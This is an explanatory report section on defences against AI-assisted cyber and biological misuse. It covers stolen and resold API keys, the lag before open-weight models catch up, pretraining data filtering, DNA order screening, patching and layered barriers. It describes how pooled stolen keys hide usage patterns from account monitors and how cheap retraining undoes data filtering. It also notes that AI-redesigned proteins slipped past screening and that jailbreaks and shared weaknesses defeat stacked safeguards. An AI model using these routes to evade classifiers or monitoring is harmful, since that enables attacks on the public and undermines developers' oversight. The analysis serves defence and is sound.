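An attacker can also buy access to a well-guarded model from a thief. Google reported in November 2026 that criminals were stealing businesses' access to AI models and running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day (cited in Heaton, 2026, *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*). Some thieves supply resellers, who pool the stolen keys and sell access by subscription. One reseller charged about $60 a month for a plan it called unlimited. In one incident, an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours.

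Chavanne (2026) reports in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* that the security company Okta found discounts of 70–90% on the black market for AI access. Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked, though many were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts. Other resellers open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trial credit, and one of these resellers had almost 900 active users.

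Many buyers probably want the models for ordinary work. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, calls this trade illegal and argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. But criminals also use stolen access, and the security company Bitsight found that an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums ran on stolen keys (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

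A classifier still checks each exchange made through stolen access, unless the account has special permissions. Stolen access mainly defeats the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is. If a reseller spreads hundreds of customers' requests over a pool of keys, each key's history mixes many people's work, and a monitor that looks for a pattern in one account may find none.

| Route | Does the developer's classifier check the requests? | What can the developer do afterwards? |
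|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a private computer | No | Almost nothing, because it can't recall the copies |
| Commercial service with weak safeguards | Only in the subjects it covers | Improve the safeguards or close accounts |
| Stolen or resold access to a well-guarded model | Usually | Cancel the key, which may belong to an innocent customer |

Attackers were using two of these routes in autumn 2026. Martin reports that the NCSC said in its notice of 24 November that attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency didn't say how many attacks used each route, so we can't tell how much misuse a better classifier could have stopped.

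### How much time does a classifier buy?

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in June, even a perfect classifier on the closed model keeps that ability from attackers for only five months. Better classifiers can make those months safer but can't extend them. Closed models keep improving, so at any time their classifiers are keeping roughly the latest few months of new abilities from attackers.

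In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI has many more short tasks than networks and considers the short tasks better evidence, which favours the four-month figure. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

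AISI's growth estimate gives a rough idea of what the lag is worth. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every d months, a lag of L months separates them from open-weight models by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a four-month lag means that the closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open models can. A seven-month lag makes them about 2.8 times as long.

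The calculation assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead of the trend in April. At the usual lag, an open-weight model would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July.

The lag before attackers have a comparable open-weight model helps only if defenders use it. For example, if defenders need two months to find the flaws that a new model can exploit, one month to repair them and three months to get the repairs installed, they need six months in total. They would finish a month early if the lag were seven months, but a four-month lag would give attackers two months in which many computers are still vulnerable. Trusted access programmes help defenders start sooner.

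AISI's estimate applies only to cyber. A few months would probably help less in biology, where new vaccines and better disease surveillance often take years.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design and each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but the researchers filtered the text for some of them.

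The filter had two stages, much like developers' classifier cascades. The first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords and passed the others, more than 90% of the total, without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A simpler "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search caught, which made up 8.42% of the main training text.

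O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they discarded questions that other models could answer without reading them, and also used a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options.

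On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology. An additional 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology didn't fully restore what the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of additional training.

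But the filter can't keep a model from using information that someone gives it. In an "open-book" test, the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing each answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented much of this use. Every combination of defences in the study failed when the researchers both supplied the information and retrained the model.

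Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. For a novice, those requirements would be the main obstacle, rather than the price.

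Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a similar test on protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.124 for viral proteins and made almost no difference for other proteins.

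Filtering worked better on larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. But most of the loss in score came from a single family of viruses, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the size of the effect could vary.

Retraining on the missing proteins almost completely restored performance for less than $80, even on the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much bigger models, though even a hundredfold increase would keep it under $8,000. Most of the necessary data is public. More encouragingly for defenders, the models mostly needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, so controlling access to new data of that kind could help.

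Filtering training data is less promising against cyber misuse, because much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill. A developer can't remove programming from the data without ruining the model for its main customers.

### Account bans and threat reports

Banning an account stops one user on one service, usually after some misuse has already happened. The user can open another account or buy resold access, which may cost only $60 a month. Anthropic issued 832 bans for cyber misuse, but that count doesn't show how many of the offenders stopped.

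Threat reports may also help other companies learn what to look for. But they cover only the developer's own models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that skilled attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. Anthropic's figures therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

A fall in misuse on one company's models can be hard to interpret. Anthropic found that the use of its models to write phishing messages had fallen by 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses of AI. The attackers may instead have moved their phishing to a cheaper model, since writing a convincing email no longer requires a leading model.

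### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who has designed a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to turn it into physical DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it, and those companies can compare the requested sequence with a database of known hazards. They may also verify the customer's identity. These checks work whether the attacker used Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all, so they are one of the few defences that cover misuse on a private computer.

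How well screening works depends on whether the order resembles something in the database. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern so that existing screening systems didn't reliably recognise them. The researchers told the screening companies before publishing, and updated systems detected the redesigned proteins much better. A later evaluation of four systems found that some of the updated ones could detect proteins of concern, but the evaluators warned that better design tools would soon require better screening.

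Each company also sees only its own orders, much as an AI developer sees only the requests sent to its own models. Chan and colleagues attribute several of the weaknesses in screening to its reliance on similarity to known hazards instead of what a sequence would do. They recommend screening for function and linking related orders across companies. Some systems can already check a sequence against a hazard database without revealing either to the other side, which might make companies more willing to cooperate.

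Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, could bypass screening because no outside company receives the order. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines. Screening also protects less against insiders, who may already have legitimate access to dangerous material and the authority to order more.

US rules on screening have relied on research funding instead of a general law. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025, an executive order instructed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, so the rules may have changed since then. A supplier that follows them voluntarily offers little protection if a competitor can legally ignore them.

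### Patching and ordinary security

A patch, or software update that repairs a flaw, also stops exploits for that flaw on every updated computer, whatever model the attacker uses. But patching can't help with a flaw that nobody has reported, and some industrial systems are difficult to take offline for an update.

It also can't help when the attacker doesn't need a flaw. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Replacing exposed passwords, limiting what each account can do and turning off unused services would stop many such intrusions.

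The NCSC judged that good practice could prevent nearly everything it saw in the autumn, but that judgement applies to attacks on familiar weaknesses. Its advice became more urgent on 1 December, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as putting less on the internet and installing patches within hours.

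Taking a system off the public internet can protect it even from flaws nobody has found yet. In earlier guidance, described in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC asked organisations to list every system that outsiders can reach and decide whether each one needs to be reachable. It also asked them to track the open-source components in their software, because AI models can search public source code for flaws.

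Installing updates within hours has its own risks, since a faulty patch can shut down a hospital or a factory. Attackers don't have to keep the target working, which is one reason they can automate more freely than defenders. Some patches also don't exist yet because there is a backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Why biology needs different defences

In cybersecurity, a software maintainer can write one patch and send it to millions of computers in a day. Organisations can use backups to restore some of what an attacker destroys, but they can't undo the theft of data.

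Nobody can patch people's immune systems the way developers patch software. Even after scientists identify a new pathogen, a vaccine or treatment has to be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed, while the disease may already be spreading. Updating a DNA-screening database is the closest biological equivalent to a patch, but it helps only before someone makes the pathogen.

Defenders in biology have one advantage because attackers need DNA, cells and laboratory equipment, and the suppliers can check their customers. The most useful defences are therefore control of materials, early detection of outbreaks and a fast medical response. Chan and colleagues list AI-assisted disease surveillance as a priority and want qualified defenders to have privileged access to the strongest models.

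The strongest models can help defenders more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. Cyber defenders can use them to find and repair flaws a few months before attackers would exploit them. Biologists have no equivalent set of flaws to fix in advance. They can prepare treatments for known threats, but these may be of little use against a new one.

### When do two barriers work better than one?

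Engineers use the term defence in depth for a system with several barriers, so that one can stop what another misses. The chance that an attempt gets past two barriers is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

If two barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, 1% of attempts get through (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If half of the attempts that beat the first barrier also beat the second, 5% get through. If every attempt that beats the first also beats the second, the second barrier adds nothing and 10% get through.

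Differences in attackers' skill are enough to make two barriers tend to fail on the same attempts. Suppose experts make 100 of 1,000 attempts and novices make the other 900, and each barrier lets through 82% of the experts' attempts and 2% of the novices'. Each barrier then lets through 100 attempts (82 plus 18) and stops 90% overall. Even if the two barriers are independent for any particular attacker, about 67 of the experts' attempts get past both (100 × 0.82²), along with fewer than one of the novices'. That is almost 7% of all attempts.

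Barriers can also share a weakness. OpenAI's checks on cyber requests mostly missed the same exchanges as its checks on answers, so using both added little. Two DNA suppliers that use the same hazard database will probably miss the same sequences. Someone who steals the login to a trusted-access account gets past both the identity check and some of the classifier's blocks.

The probabilities of getting past each barrier multiply only when the attacker must get through every one, and in other cases one is enough. If Claude and ChatGPT could both do the work, the attacker needs to get past only one of their classifiers. If an open-weight model can do the same work, the attacker can avoid both.

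A developer therefore has to test defences together against an attacker who adapts to all of them, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Training-data filtering and the second safeguard in their study resisted different attacks, so the pair looked strong until the researchers combined the attacks.

A classifier and DNA screening are less likely to fail together, because the classifier checks a conversation and the screening checks a physical order. Wording that misleads the classifier doesn't change the DNA sequence being ordered. The same is true of a classifier and a software patch, because a jailbreak can't reopen a flaw that the patch has fixed. But a well-funded group of trained biologists might avoid both the classifier and the DNA supplier by using an open-weight model and the group's own DNA synthesizer.
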